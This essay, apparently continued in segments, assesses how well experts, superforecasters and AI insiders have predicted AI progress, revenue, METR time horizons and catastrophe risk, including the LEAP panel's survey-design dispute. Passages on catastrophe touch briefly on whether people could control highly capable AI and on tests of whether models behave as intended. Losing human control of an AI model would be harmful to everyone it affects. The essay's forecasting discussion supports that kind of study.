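The forecasts of test scores were close, except in cybersecurity. Some people had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. OpenAI also raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

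The forecasters, whom outsiders might have accused of hype, underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two. One reason was that the survey gave them an old starting figure, from August 2024. By the end of that year, Epoch estimated, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters had expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters were also too confident that the public would share their worries, and public concern grew much less than they had expected.

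People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest at forecasting AI test scores a year ahead. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks high scores on research tasks bring automated research close, while Ege Erdil thinks the tests leave out most of what makes research hard. If both predict the same score, that score gives no reason to prefer either view. A record of good one-year forecasts therefore shows that someone understands the tests, but it is very weak evidence about whose long-range view is right.

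Individual experts have recently predicted both too much progress and too little. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but too slow to reach eight hours by August.

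Five months later Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters and was by then at METR, erred the other way. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March a model had reached roughly 12 hours, although she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

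Uncertainty in METR's time horizon measurements makes exact forecasts hard to score. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of 24 hours could therefore be correct even if METR measures 12.

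### Test scores and useful work

Forecasting a test score is different from forecasting what AI will do in the world. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of ability.

METR found a similar gap that November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which called for judgment. Models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.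 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, unlike choosing a research direction. An insider who has watched a model progress from school problems to famous theorems therefore has good evidence about how models will do on checkable work, but weaker evidence about other work. Models may well catch up on other work, since the length of checkable tasks they can finish has kept growing, but nobody can tell from a trend in test scores when that will happen.

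### Asking the same experts twice

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results.

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The institute asked again in April and May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers of the 264 experts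 and superforecasters who had replied both times.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. The panel's mood was steadier than the mood online, even though AI companies released several much stronger models in those nine months. But one point on this scale separates electricity from agriculture, so a forecaster could change her mind considerably and still count as unmoved. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. By the spring, they gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, which is roughly the definition of transformative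 AI.

The panel's near-term forecasts were less accurate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the increase the panel expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. If the figure then doubled only once every seven months, METR's original estimate of the trend, it would pass six hours by early December.

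The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks at that reliability until 2030. The seven-month trend, extended from the May figure, reaches eight hours in early 2027, and a faster trend reaches it sooner. So the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, or have given the trend little weight. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was closer to the trend.

Mathematics surprised the panel too. *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, Bazir's summary of an early round, reports that the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved about a year after the panel's first report. A single event given a 20% chance can happen without the forecast being bad, but the panel's misses on mathematics, test scores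 and time horizons were mostly in the same direction.

### A dispute about one question

The panel's most quoted figure was that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of the previous years, not how likely rapid progress was.

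titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% of the panel to say "rapid" mistakenly if it does not. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The question rewards accuracy by squared error, for which that average is the best answer. Under a different scoring rule, based on the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 20%. Neither is her actual belief of 23%.

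Some respondents probably also didn't answer the question as written. It ran to more than three pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some answers were probably plain probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can tell which. Another critic complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and said that offering it as the lowest choice would push answers upwards.

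The institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its public summary, but defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so researchers can score a forecast of the panel's vote but not a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the method separates a stubborn person's private opinion from what that person expects their peers to conclude. He also noted that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, one of eighteen.

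These are fair reasons to include such a question, but they don't justify reporting its answers as beliefs about AI, so the correction was needed. The same design affects the panel's date for artificial general intelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Once the 20% chance of no agreement is included, the year by which these experts would give even odds is probably in the later 2050s.

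### Insiders' own dates

None of these groups is made up of insiders. Insiders have rarely made public forecasts precise enough to score. People remember the bold forecasts more easily than the cautious ones, so any list of them is a biased sample.

| Who and when | Forecast or goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still wanted more radiologists in 2025 |
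| OpenAI, July 2023 | Work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people | OpenAI broke up the team after ten months |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | True of some teams by autumn 2025, but not of the industry |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had met the goal |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Still open |

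Amodei added that AI might write essentially all code within a year. In October 2025 he said that his 90% prediction had already come true within Anthropic and some of its customers. But Google, which had some of the best models, reported that month that AI was generating about half of its new code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. Amodei was right about the direction, and probably about Anthropic and those customers, but his prediction was too early for other companies.

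Hinton made a similar mistake about radiology. Programs did learn to read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also examine patients, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hospitals, regulators and insurers moved more slowly than the software. In both cases, the mistake was to judge how quickly other people would rely on a machine from what it could do in a favourable setting. But insiders do not always overestimate how quickly society will adopt AI. The forecasters for 2025 underestimated how fast customers would pay for it.

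OpenAI's research-intern goal is the insiders' best result, but it is hard to score. Sam Altman had warned that the company might fail completely, so its success is more informative than keeping a safe promise would be. But "intern" has no exact meaning, and OpenAI judged its own success. In November it reported that during October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Readers could disagree about whether that makes the agents interns. A company's goal also differs from a forecast because the company can put money and staff into meeting it, as van Lente's researchers did after promising useful membranes.

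OpenAI met its goal for making AI more capable but abandoned its goal for making it controllable. One company's record on two goals is too little to prove a general rule, but it matches the fears some employees have voiced.

Legg has kept the same date for more than fifteen years, while the median date in surveys of researchers has moved from 2061 to 2047. In November 2026 he gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028. A single forecast like this cannot be simply right or wrong, but it can be compared with another. Suppose a sceptic gave the same event 5%. If it happens, Legg will have given it thirteen times the sceptic's probability, which is strong evidence for his view over the sceptic's. If it does not, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 2.7 times Legg's probability, which is much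 weaker evidence for the sceptic. The comparison works only if they agree beforehand on what "minimal AGI" means.

### What insiders can see

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they know things outsiders don't. They use models months before the public does, see the results of failed tests, and know which methods still improve with more computing power. In November 2026 many of them were reportedly judging unreleased models that no outside academic could examine. A sceptic who studies only public models may be right about those models but unaware of more recent progress in the field.

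The case for taking insiders' mood as evidence is strongest for the near future. Outsiders can check it later, when a company releases a model and everyone can see whether the earlier excitement or fear was justified. Insiders were right about mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when the results that had shocked them became published proofs. They were wrong about GPT-5, whose launch in the summer of 2025 was disappointing. Talk from inside a company is therefore informative on average, but it has been wrong recently enough to warrant some care.

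Outsiders now get some of the private evidence second hand. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. Readers could not check the redacted parts, but METR does not sell AI, and Anthropic's staff are probably more likely to share errors with each other than with METR. At double the speed, a year's progress would take six months, which would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion.

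At present, outsiders can only choose whether to believe a frightened employee. Insiders could make their private knowledge easier to judge by publishing short, dated forecasts of what the next public models will do. A few years of these forecasts would show how much of insiders' confidence comes from what they have seen.

### Catastrophe

Insiders trying to predict an AI catastrophe have none of the conditions that help experts judge well. No such catastrophe has happened, so no insider has seen one, even in private. It could happen only once, and an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

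In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not identify whose long-term forecasts to trust, although researchers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and how likely they thought the various disasters were. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others.

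In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters have since been found to underestimate AI's abilities. That may count against their low figure, and the expert panel's later answers give a rough idea of how much.

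In the spring of 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two of its scenarios.

| By | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If AI progress is rapid until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
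| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplied the estimate for 2100 by five. The same increase would raise the sceptics' 0.12% to 0.6%, still less than a thirtieth of the worried experts' 20%. This comparison is rough because the two questions define catastrophe differently. But it suggests that most of the disagreement is about whether people could control highly capable AI, and what would happen if they could not, rather than about how capable AI will become.

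The same figures show how far insiders' knowledge should move someone who has no strong view. If she thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, her estimate for 2100 is halfway between 2% and 10%, or 6%. If insiders convince her that rapid progress is 90% likely, her estimate rises to about 9%. That is a substantial increase, and she relies on insiders only to judge the pace of progress, which they are in a good position to know.

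Evan Hubinger put the chance that everyone would die within ten years at more than 10%. The panel's answers for rapid progress imply only a 1% to 5% chance of a less extreme disaster over a similar period, so he must be relying on something more than the speed of progress. Part of it is evidence. His team tests whether models behave as intended and knows how often the methods fail, so outsiders should take his doubts about those methods seriously. The rest is a judgment about what a misbehaving superintelligence would do and whether anyone could stop it. He has arguments for that judgment but no more observations than his critics have.

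People will be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance it would come by 2031. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

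On these questions, unlike on extinction, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. The next group of answers from the persuasion tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.
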